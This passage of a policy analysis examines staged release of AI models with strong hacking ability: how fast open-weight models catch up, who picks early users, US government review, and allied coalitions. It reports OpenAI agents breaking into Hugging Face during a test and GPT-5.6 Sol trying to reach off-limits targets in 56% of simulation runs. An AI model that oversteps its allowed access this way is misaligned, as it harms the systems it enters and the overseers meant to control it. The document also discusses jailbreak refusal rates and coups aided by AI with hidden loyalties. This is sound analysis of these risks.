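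AISI measures the lag by finding the older closed model that a new open-weight model matches on the same tests, then counting the months between their releases. In July it reported on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that this estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

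Later that month, it looked as though they might take a while. AISI and the US standards agency, NIST, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and found that it reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it did complete the attack once. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% on tests of exploiting flaws, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

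Three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company first removed hacking material from the training data, which cut the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above Kimi K3's 33%. Maier (2026) noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 4 November. In December, AISI reported that the new model had caught up with Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

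| Closed model | Model that caught up | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | GPT-5.5, closed | Under a month |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026), short tasks | GLM-5.2, open-weight | 4 months |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025), simulated attacks | GLM-5.2, open-weight | Almost 7 months |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026), simulated attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro, open-weight | About 5 months, or 21 weeks |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026), indirect comparison | Kimi K3.1 Pro, open-weight | At most about 7 months, or 30 weeks |

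The last row is indirect because AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 rather than Mythos Preview. Epoch AI described Mythos 5 as a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, so a model that equals Mythos 5 should be at least as good as Mythos Preview. Both Kimi lags run from the American model's announcement to the date Moonshot set for publishing the weights. Anthropic had Mythos Preview in-house before April, so the full imitation lag was somewhat longer, but the first wave could not use that extra time.

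The match between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 is also uncertain. On a small simulated network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). With so few attempts, Kimi's true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%, and Mythos 5's from about 3% to 56%. Neither model broke into AISI's hardest network, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had. None of the networks had people defending them. Still, Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing, and each successful attack cost only about $42.

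These dates show how much the timing of a wave matters. Suppose a defender takes four weeks to find a flaw and another nine (the 63-day average in *The Oracle's Gambit*) to fix it and install the fix. Counting from April, Glasswing's waves would have finished as follows.

| Start of access | Weeks already gone | Weeks until the flaw is fixed | Finished within 30 weeks? | Finished within 21 weeks? |
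|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, launch partners | 0 | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| June, second wave | 8 | 21 | Yes | Barely |
| October, open applications | 26 | 39 | No | No |

An organisation that got access in October had about four weeks to look for flaws in its own systems before anyone could download a model as good as Mythos Preview. It could still benefit from repairs by earlier members, and from any lead that newer Mythos models might have over Kimi. Some earlier members also lost time to interruptions, such as the US order in June that barred foreign nationals from using Mythos.

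July's results would have been a poor guide to how much time remained. Kimi K3 was then far behind the best American models, but its successor caught up with the June frontier about 15 weeks later. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier sometime in 2027, which is too imprecise for planning repairs.

### Theft, copying and borrowed accounts

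Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without waiting for training costs to fall. Bernardi and colleagues recall that in 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's language model Llama online a week after Meta gave approved researchers access. Members of a programme like Glasswing use the model without receiving the weights, so they cannot leak them in this way. A thief would have to take them from the developer or from a company that runs the model for the developer. Pilz and colleagues list rival companies, states and major terrorist groups among those who might try.

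Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using the best answers of Claude Fable, Anthropic's publicly available model, to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that copying could explain why Kimi K3 was better at general work than at hacking, since most of the copied answers may have covered general knowledge and programming. If so, Fable's safeguards may have slowed the spread of hacking skills by blocking examples of them. The accusation concerns Kimi K3, not the later model. According to Maier, Moonshot attributes the later model's gains to much more reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error.

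Distillation gives developers another reason to begin with a small wave. Rivals can learn only from answers they can obtain, so restricting access may lengthen the time they need to imitate the model, as well as determining who benefits in the meantime.

More members also mean more accounts for an intruder to take over. Suppose each member has a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of losing control of an account, independently of the others. Over seven months, the chance of at least one takeover is about 30% with 50 members and 75% with 200. A takeover does less lasting damage than the theft of model weights, because the developer can close a hijacked account once it notices.

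The US government has few ways to lengthen the lag. Its framework for reviewing new models before release is voluntary and places no restrictions on open models once they are out, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Officials have considered other measures, including trade restrictions on Chinese developers. These restrictions could reduce American companies' use of Chinese models but would not stop an attacker from running a downloaded copy.

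### When the secret is a piece of mathematics

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how to stage the release of knowledge about weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had promptly reported them to the US government. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

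Closing someone's account does not make them forget a mathematical result they have already learned. Even a warning helps rivals a little, because they learn from it that there is something to find. The companies also disclosed that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Defenders need to know that, but it also helps attackers narrow their search.

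Keeping the details secret harms defenders less here than with an ordinary software flaw. A vendor needs the details of a flaw to patch it, but a bank can switch to post-quantum encryption without knowing what is wrong with the old kind, provided it believes the warning.

Switching to post-quantum encryption takes far longer than any lag measured so far. NIST published the first post-quantum standards in 2024, and governments have set deadlines running to 2035 (Parekh, 2026, *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door*). Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what the weaknesses are, brought their own switch forward by several years and still expect it to last into the first half of 2027. Switching also cannot protect messages that an eavesdropper recorded under the old encryption.

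The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly wanted to slow the discoveries themselves. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit later work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likened the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". In response to such reports, the NSA has denied that it is slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Anthropic has since barred its customers from using Claude to break encryption (CBS News, *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption*).

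There is a reasonable case for pausing research. If replacing encryption takes years, most defenders will not finish before a new attack is used against them, and a spy can steal a finished attack. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Shafi Goldwasser (2026) nevertheless argues against slowing research. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, but doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If they do spread, slowing legitimate research would leave adversaries free to find the same weaknesses while defenders got no warning.

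The disagreement depends on how soon someone else would make the discovery. If rivals trail in mathematics by about as much as they do in hacking, a one-year pause could use up the entire warning period. If nobody else would find the weakness for a decade, leaving it undiscovered would be safer. The measured lags support Goldwasser's argument, although they come from hacking tests and may not carry over to mathematics. Her argument is less persuasive about theft, because spies can't steal the result from a lab if the lab never produces it.

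### Repairs that fit and repairs that do not

A lag of 21 to 30 weeks is enough for some kinds of repair but not others.

| Kind of repair | Time needed | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Software that updates itself, such as a browser | Often weeks to repair and days to install | Yes |
| Software that a company's own staff must update | About nine weeks on average | Yes, if the search starts early |
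| Open-source code with volunteer maintainers | Only 12% of reported flaws had a known patch after 30 weeks | Mostly not |
| Systems that hospitals and utilities run day and night | Depends on when operators can interrupt them | Often only with a stopgap, such as isolating a machine |
| Encryption across whole economies | Until as late as 2035 | No |

The open-source figure slightly overstates the problem, because Anthropic sent some of its reports shortly before the count. The nine-week average for company software understates it, because some machines take far longer to patch and an attacker needs to find only one of them.

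Developers have the most control over a, the wait for access. Admitting a water company in April instead of October would have given it 26 more weeks, while halving a nine-week repair would save four and a half. Early admission does little for repairs that take years, because those have to begin before the capability exists. Organisations can start replacing their encryption now only because cryptographers spent years preparing for quantum computers, a different threat that has yet to arrive.

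## Who chooses the first wave

Someone has to decide which organisations get a model in April and which wait until October. Developers made the first choices in 2026, and the US government began taking part in June. The third premise requires selectors to choose well and not abuse their power, but outsiders know little about how developers or the government decide.

### Six rules and three applicants

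A developer can't simply admit every deserving defender at once, because each new member adds costs and security risks. Whoever chooses could rank applicants by how many people a failure of their systems would affect, how well they could use the model, how secure they are, how much they need help, how much they would pay, or how much the government trusts them.

These rules conflict. Imagine a cloud company whose services reach 500 million people, a rural hospital group with 400,000 patients and two computer staff, and a volunteer who maintains a piece of code inside software that two billion people use. A plausible ranking, with 1 as the first choice, looks like this:

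| Rule | Cloud company | Hospital group | Volunteer maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People a failure would affect | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Ability to use the model well | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Security of the applicant | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Need | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Political trust | Depends on who is in office | Depends on who is in office | Depends on who is in office |

Some of these rankings are debatable. A volunteer with one laptop may be easier to secure than a hospital group with a thousand staff accounts, but would probably do worse on a checklist of background checks and network controls. Still, each applicant comes first under at least one rule, and a selector who added up the ranks would choose the cloud company.

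A selector who wants to protect as many people as possible should judge each applicant by how many more people would be protected if it had access. If N people depend on the applicant's systems, and access raises the chance of fixing a serious flaw in time from p₀ to p₁, the expected gain is N × (p₁ − p₀). The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Applicant | Chance without access | Chance with access | Expected extra people protected |
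|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 80% | 90% | 50 million |
| Hospital group, model only | 10% | 20% | 40,000 |
| Hospital group, with a visiting engineer | 10% | 60% | 200,000 |
| Maintainer, model only | 10% | 12% | 40 million |
| Maintainer, with help to write and test patches | 10% | 40% | 600 million |

The cloud company scores higher than the maintainer if the developer offers only the model, but much lower if the developer also offers help with patches. The hospital group comes last either way, but the formula gives a stolen password and a cancelled operation the same weight. With an engineer's help, the hospital group would deserve the place more than the cloud company if a failure at the hospital group did over 250 times as much harm per person as one at the cloud company. A failure that shuts an emergency department could conceivably do that much harm. The calculation leaves out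 payment, and it includes political trust only as evidence that an applicant won't misuse the model or lose control of it.

### When the developer chooses

The developer knows the most about what its model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra broke out of a well-protected browser's isolation and ran commands on the computer beneath it. Astra also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control. Unlike an overall score for hacking ability, results like these indicate that browser and operating-system makers need early access.

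But the developer also has a commercial interest in the choice. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reports that the organisations Anthropic and OpenAI chose often included major business customers. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, while both developers were considering selling shares to the public. A developer in that position has reason to please large customers, even if it also wants to protect the public.

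Partners can gain at their competitors' expense too. Suppose two security firms sell one-year contracts, with renewals spread evenly through the year, and only one firm has the new model during the eight weeks between Glasswing's first two waves. About 15% of all contracts come up for renewal in that time, and the firm with the model can offer those customers a service its rival can't match. Some of the rival's customers may switch and not return when it gets access.

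A developer following its commercial interest would often choose the same companies as one serving the public interest, because the largest customers tend to run the most widely used systems. The choices differ more for applicants who can't pay. Developers can partly correct this by offering free use. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI promised $1 billion in credits to Daybreak participants when it released Astra. Credits would remove the hospital group's disadvantage under the payment rule, but the group would still have only two computer staff.

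### When the government chooses

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. The order also directs officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a coming model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with officials to select those partners. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing a model.

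The 30 days of review come before the first wave, so they delay the defenders whom staging is supposed to help. A full review would take about a fifth of the 21 weeks that separated Mythos 5 from a comparable open-weight model. The government can check its own systems during that time, but a water company has to wait. The original plan gave officials longer, and Leicht's *Locked Down* credits the shorter review to a campaign by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI.

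The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the administration's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations would do badly if ability or payment decided who got access first. Another argument for government selection is that officials have intelligence about which systems hostile states are targeting, have no model to sell, and answer to people whom voters can remove.

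The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies weaknesses in the plan. Developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about many models could also attract attackers.

#### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the launch while they built a framework for testing new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told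 staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer or to limit the launch to about 20 customers.

Others described the government's role as smaller. OpenAI wrote in its public announcement only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. A White House official told CNBC that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". By these accounts OpenAI still chose the partners, but Altman's words to staff suggest that it needed permission. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the best route to a broad release, but said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

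The limited release began on 26 June. Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" with the commerce and treasury secretaries, according to Fortune (2026). After the government approved, OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July. The first wave therefore lasted 13 days, far less than the 13 weeks estimated earlier for a repair, so it could not have given defenders much of a head start. It mainly gave OpenAI and its partners more time for testing.

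#### Trusted partners and an unpublished framework

In July the government set up Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the order had called for, to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. One of CNBC's sources said that Gold Eagle would also let the White House decide which companies could use new models. Leicht writes that the administration stopped Anthropic from expanding Glasswing. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership in the trusted-partner programme as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

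Sacks objected to the new controls after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. As CNBC reported, he argued that the United States would lose the AI race by slowing itself down with rules other countries would ignore. His argument became stronger when Kimi K3's successor caught up with Mythos 5.

Officials presented the finished framework to selected companies on 4 August and did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from attendees' accounts in reports such as Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks". Several parts of the government take part in each review, during which the model must stay in a secure environment with a log of everyone who uses it. Axios could not establish which trusted partners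 would get early access.

Companies that attended had trouble consulting the rules afterwards, because officials did not let them scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Companies that weren't invited knew even less, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that they would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders still did not know, among other things, which models it covered.

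#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI itself chose to slow the next major release, its Astra model. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a level defined in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A White House official said that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

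OpenAI used the delay to strengthen Astra's safeguards. In its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures exclude the effect of the separate filters that OpenAI also uses.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level. Two days later it released the model to a limited group of Daybreak organisations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking features for a small group of testers and planned to give them to members of Daybreak Blue next. It acknowledged that the restriction would prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber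 tools* (2026).

| | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Who slowed the release | The US government, by request | OpenAI |
| Reason | Security concerns while officials built a testing framework | Hacking ability that might be critical |
| First outside users | About 20 partners | A limited group of Daybreak organisations |
| Time from first wave to general availability | 13 days | Days, as planned, but without the most advanced hacking features |

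The rule that led OpenAI to delay Astra is public, so anyone can argue about whether the company applied it correctly, but OpenAI gave no comparable rule for choosing the small group of testers.

### The charge of licensing without public rules

Critics from different political camps have described the government's role as licensing under another name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours rapid technological progress, made the charge on the day GPT-5.6 launched. The liberal Center for American Progress developed it further in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On this view, OpenAI's agreement was only nominally voluntary, because the government had used export controls two weeks earlier to force Anthropic's newest models off the market, and a company that had seen this happen would be reluctant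 to refuse a request.

Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the government could not impose compulsory licensing without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop it from trying. A developer that agrees to a government request has less protection, because there may be no order for a court to strike down. The law firm HSF Kramer suggests that companies in Anthropic's position may get faster and better results by negotiating than by suing. Each company that follows this advice makes an informal system harder to challenge.

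Secret rules also create opportunities for favouritism. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. A president could also delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, and there is no public evidence that officials have chosen partners this way. But outsiders would struggle to detect such favouritism without published criteria or a list of refusals.

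Secrecy can also help large companies without anyone intending it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, and that groups on both left and right want the framework published. A small developer can't design its testing around rules that only its larger competitors have seen. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on AI oversight, argues that the work "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026).

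The critics' complaint about procedure is well supported, since OpenAI waited for official approval before the broad release of GPT-5.6. Their case is weaker if they mean that officials now control every release, because OpenAI delayed Astra on its own initiative. The Center for American Progress also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Keeping some of the testing process secret makes sense because a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, but this doesn't justify keeping the criteria for choosing trusted partners secret.

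### Exclusive access as a source of power

Besides corruption in choosing partners, a less familiar problem is that AI could help someone seize power, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI could do much of the work those people did. The paper identifies three developments that would make a coup easier: AI systems loyal to a particular leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities for a few people.

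In their account, exclusive access is dangerous even if nobody has tampered with the model. Suppose a small group can use an AI far better than any other at planning, hacking and designing weapons. The institutions that would normally resist the group, such as courts, opposition parties and rival companies, then have to do so with weaker tools. The danger grows with the size and length of the lead, and shrinks as more independent organisations get access.

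Staged rollout creates exclusive access on purpose, so this argument counts against it when the alternative is rapid release. But staging is less dangerous than an embargo, because it gives more organisations the capability. Their independence matters as well as their number, since fifty companies that depend on one government for contracts offer less of a check than ten organisations that don't. Nothing in the 2026 releases gave anyone the means to take over a country, and the 20 companies with early access to GPT-5.6 had it alone for less than two weeks. The concern is mainly about applying the same arrangement to much more capable models.

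Leicht describes how control could become concentrated without anyone planning it. Once the NSA sees each model first, officials who are worried about one can delay it without banning it, by extending the tests or returning a call on Monday instead of Friday. Each delay looks reasonable, but over time the burden of proof shifts from officials, who had to show that release was dangerous, to the developer, who has to show that it is safe. A government with this much control could eventually use the most advanced AI to monitor chips and competing developers, which would keep others from catching up. Leicht doesn't think the officials are malicious, and expects many people to welcome each step because the risks are real.

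#### The developer comes before the first wave

Rules for choosing partners leave out the developer, which always has the model first. OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 for about a month before any partner got it, and the public got it 13 days after the partners, so OpenAI had the model at least six weeks before ordinary customers. It had Astra for at least 27 days, from 7 August to 3 September, before the first Daybreak organisations got it. Both figures are minimums, because OpenAI must have had a working version of each model before it could show or test it.

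A developer can use that time to improve its own products, look for flaws in its competitors' software, and build the next model with help from existing ones. OpenAI said that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, which was a first for the company. The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December also came from tests of models that nobody else could use.

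Developers may also run a model with fewer safeguards than any customer gets. OpenAI's production safeguards were off when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The company later built a simulation of the incident, with hard tasks and tempting targets that were off limits to the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed some larger runs for longer, until it had set stricter security requirements.

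The executive order gives officials a way to see a model early but places no limit on how the developer uses it. The August framework reportedly restricts employees' access during the government's review. If that covers the developer's own staff, it does limit the developer's use, but for at most 30 days and only at companies that volunteer.

### Possible remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to publish the selection criteria. A developer or agency could state how it weighs the number of people at risk, the applicant's ability and the applicant's security, and could report how many applicants it admits and refuses. A rejected hospital would then know whether to hire staff or improve its login security. But dishonest applicants would also learn what to fake, so selectors would need to keep some of their checks secret. Published criteria may also be slow to change when a new model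 has unexpected abilities.

An appeal would help applicants whom a selector had misjudged or treated unfairly, but it would have to be fast. A two-week appeal would use up about a tenth of a 21-week head start, and an ordinary court case would probably outlast the head start entirely. The 13-day wave for GPT-5.6 would have ended before most courts could hold a hearing. A small standing panel could decide within days, but its experts would have to be paid to stay available and trusted with secret information. The Center for American Progress wants judicial review, and possibly a congressional override, for government restrictions on a model. These would be more useful against a long restriction than against one mistaken refusal.

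A time limit reduces the damage from a bad choice of partners. For example, access could widen automatically after 12 weeks unless the selector published a reason for waiting. The executive order limits the government's review to 30 days but sets no limit on how long trusted partners may be the only users. An automatic date is also risky, because a serious flaw in the safeguards could appear in week 11. If the date is hard to extend, the selector might then have to release a model it knows is unsafe, but a date that is easy to extend would have little effect.

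Another option is to divide the choice among several selectors. Leicht would involve civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators, so that intelligence agencies could not claim to be the only ones with the necessary expertise. How well this works depends on how the selectors combine their decisions. Suppose each of three selectors wrongly refuses 20% of good applicants and wrongly admits 5% of dangerous ones, and their mistakes are independent.

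| Rule for admission | Good applicants refused | Dangerous applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| One selector decides | 20% | 5% |
| All three must agree | 49% | About 0.01% |
| Any one can admit | 0.8% | 14% |
| Two of three must agree | 10% | 0.7% |

If all three selectors must agree, almost half of the good applicants lose their place, which is a serious drawback in a programme meant to help defenders. A majority vote wrongly admits and wrongly rejects fewer applicants than a single selector does. Most of this improvement would disappear if all three selectors relied on the same classified assessment, because they would then tend to make the same mistakes. Three reviews also cost more than one and put applicants' security details in more places, and the slowest reviewer could delay everyone's access.

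## Widening access to allied countries

The companies and officials choosing early users in 2026 were American, but much of the software at risk runs in other countries. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April, its named partners included one American bank and no European banks. If a staged rollout is limited to American institutions, allies must wait for general release, much as adversaries do. Several people who want to restrict powerful AI have therefore also proposed ways to include allies.

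### Proposals for a coalition

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a well-known plan for widening access to allied countries in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep key resources from its adversaries. Its lead would give it military superiority, and it would offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries in return for their support. Amodei hoped that adversaries would eventually gain more by accepting the offer than by competing. Countries would earn access by joining the coalition, whereas Glasswing's members earned it by maintaining software that many people depend on.

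Amodei described the coalition in more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another against AI attacks and reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would begin with democracies and later admit other countries that met its standards. Amodei did not say how soon members would get a new model, or whether the United States could take it away.

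In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that a small alliance of democracies develop superintelligence together. A much wider group of countries would share in its peaceful uses if they accepted safety rules and agreed not to build their own superintelligence. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) drew on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which he used America's lead in nuclear technology to make commitments about promoting its benefits and limiting its dangers. O'Keefe wants the United States and its allies to do something similar by regulating the AI supply chain.

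*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out the most detailed plan. The US government, allied governments and leading companies would train the most advanced models together, in a partnership that grows in five phases.

| Phase | What the partnership does |
|---|---|
| 1. Agreement | Settles funding, partners and location, and orders the next generation of chips in advance |
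| 2. Pilot | Builds a computing cluster, trains one advanced model and gives participating countries access |
| 3. Expansion | Repeats the process with newer chips if the pilot works, and widens access |
| 4. Consolidation | Takes in the remaining private and national projects, and gets the best chips first |
| 5. Agreements with adversaries | Hosts monitoring and inspections that reassure countries outside it |

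Belfield's plan concerns who builds AI, but it also includes a form of staged rollout. He compares the partnership to the F-35 fighter programme, in which an ally's tier reflects how much it pays, how much technology it receives and how early it gets the aircraft. Allies could use the finished model over the internet, or licensed organisations in each country could hold copies of its weights.

Belfield ranks this partnership against a purely private project and one run solely by the US government. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. He offers these rankings as his own judgements in an unsettled debate. He also expects the US government to make the final decisions after consulting its allies, so an ally could object or leave but could not stop the United States from withdrawing a model.

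### Three reasons to include allies

The first reason to widen access is that allies share software and infrastructure. In *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, Seers quotes Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey as saying that "no country can seal itself off from the cross-border nature of systems". Whoever decides on access in one country may undervalue repairs in another. Suppose that fixing a European payment system in time would prevent $100 million of expected losses, $30 million of them in the United States, and that giving its operator access would create $40 million of expected losses for Americans through theft or misuse. Access would be worthwhile overall, but a US official who counted only American losses would refuse it.

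Organisations outside the first wave, such as a German bank, still get Microsoft's fixes to Windows. They need access, or help from someone who has it, mainly for software they wrote themselves.

Allies also control parts of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes essential chipmaking machines, Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced chips, and firms in Japan and South Korea carry out other steps. Belfield argues that these countries could put their resources into a joint project without the United States, which gives them some leverage. He thinks they would much rather join an American project, partly because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence. Their leverage is a reason to offer the Netherlands or Taiwan something valuable, though not necessarily early access to a model that finds software flaws. This argument does not apply to an ally that runs equally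 vulnerable software but has no role in the chip supply chain.

The last reason is that several elected governments have a more legitimate claim than one company or country to make decisions that affect everybody. Belfield adds that an adversary would have less to fear from a joint project, because an American president could not easily persuade every ally to support a surprise attack in secret. The Toda Peace Institute accepts that coordination among democracies is a start but objects that the dangers fall on everyone. It wants a body with support beyond any one coalition, working with the United Nations, to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

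| Reason | Countries with the strongest claim | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Shared software and infrastructure | Those where a failure would spread furthest, such as banking centres | Early access, or help with repairs |
| Chip supply | The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea | A benefit worth their cooperation |
| Legitimacy | As many affected countries as possible | A say in decisions |

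The risk of espionage counts against all three. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the project that built the first atomic bomb, was a British citizen. Belfield replies that the United States already shares highly sensitive intelligence with close allies, and that American agencies could run security for a joint project. Their security would protect a model on American servers better than copies of its weights held abroad.

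### The objection that nobody can win the race

Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the coalition strategy could end in disaster for its own members. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argues that if the West develops AI quickly, as Amodei's plan calls for, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will neglect safety to finish first. They would be racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as a person. Tegmark believes researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He calls this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides lose if either one finishes.

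Tegmark would instead let companies build any AI tool that meets national safety standards, but would forbid AGI until someone can show it can be controlled. He expects the United States and China each to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft, and then to press other countries to follow.

Amodei agrees that racing is dangerous but draws the opposite conclusion. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he accepted that China would pull ahead if the United States simply slowed down. He argued that democracies have to be ahead partly because a close contest creates pressure to race. He conceded that trying to combine a lead with safety "may be futile". Belfield likewise expects a partnership with a clear lead to have more time for testing and security.

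This reply depends on how the lead compares with the time left to finish safety work. The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on hacking tests after about five months. A five-month lead is useful if the remaining safety work takes three months, but Tegmark would accept a wait of a couple of decades for AGI. Export controls on chips might lengthen the lead, but it would have to be dozens of times longer to cover that wait. A commenter on Tegmark's post noted that people also disagree about whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who fears authoritarian rule more might race even with a short lead.

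Tegmark's argument is much weaker against sharing a model that already exists. A European agency can use Mythos to look for flaws without anyone training the next model sooner. His argument applies when the offer of access is part of a plan to get ahead of China, as in Amodei's coalition.

### An earlier attempt to rank countries

The US government had already tried to sort countries by how far it trusted them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) called keeping the most advanced AI within a small group of American allies a "strategy of control". In January 2025, shortly before Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which put countries into three tiers.

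| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
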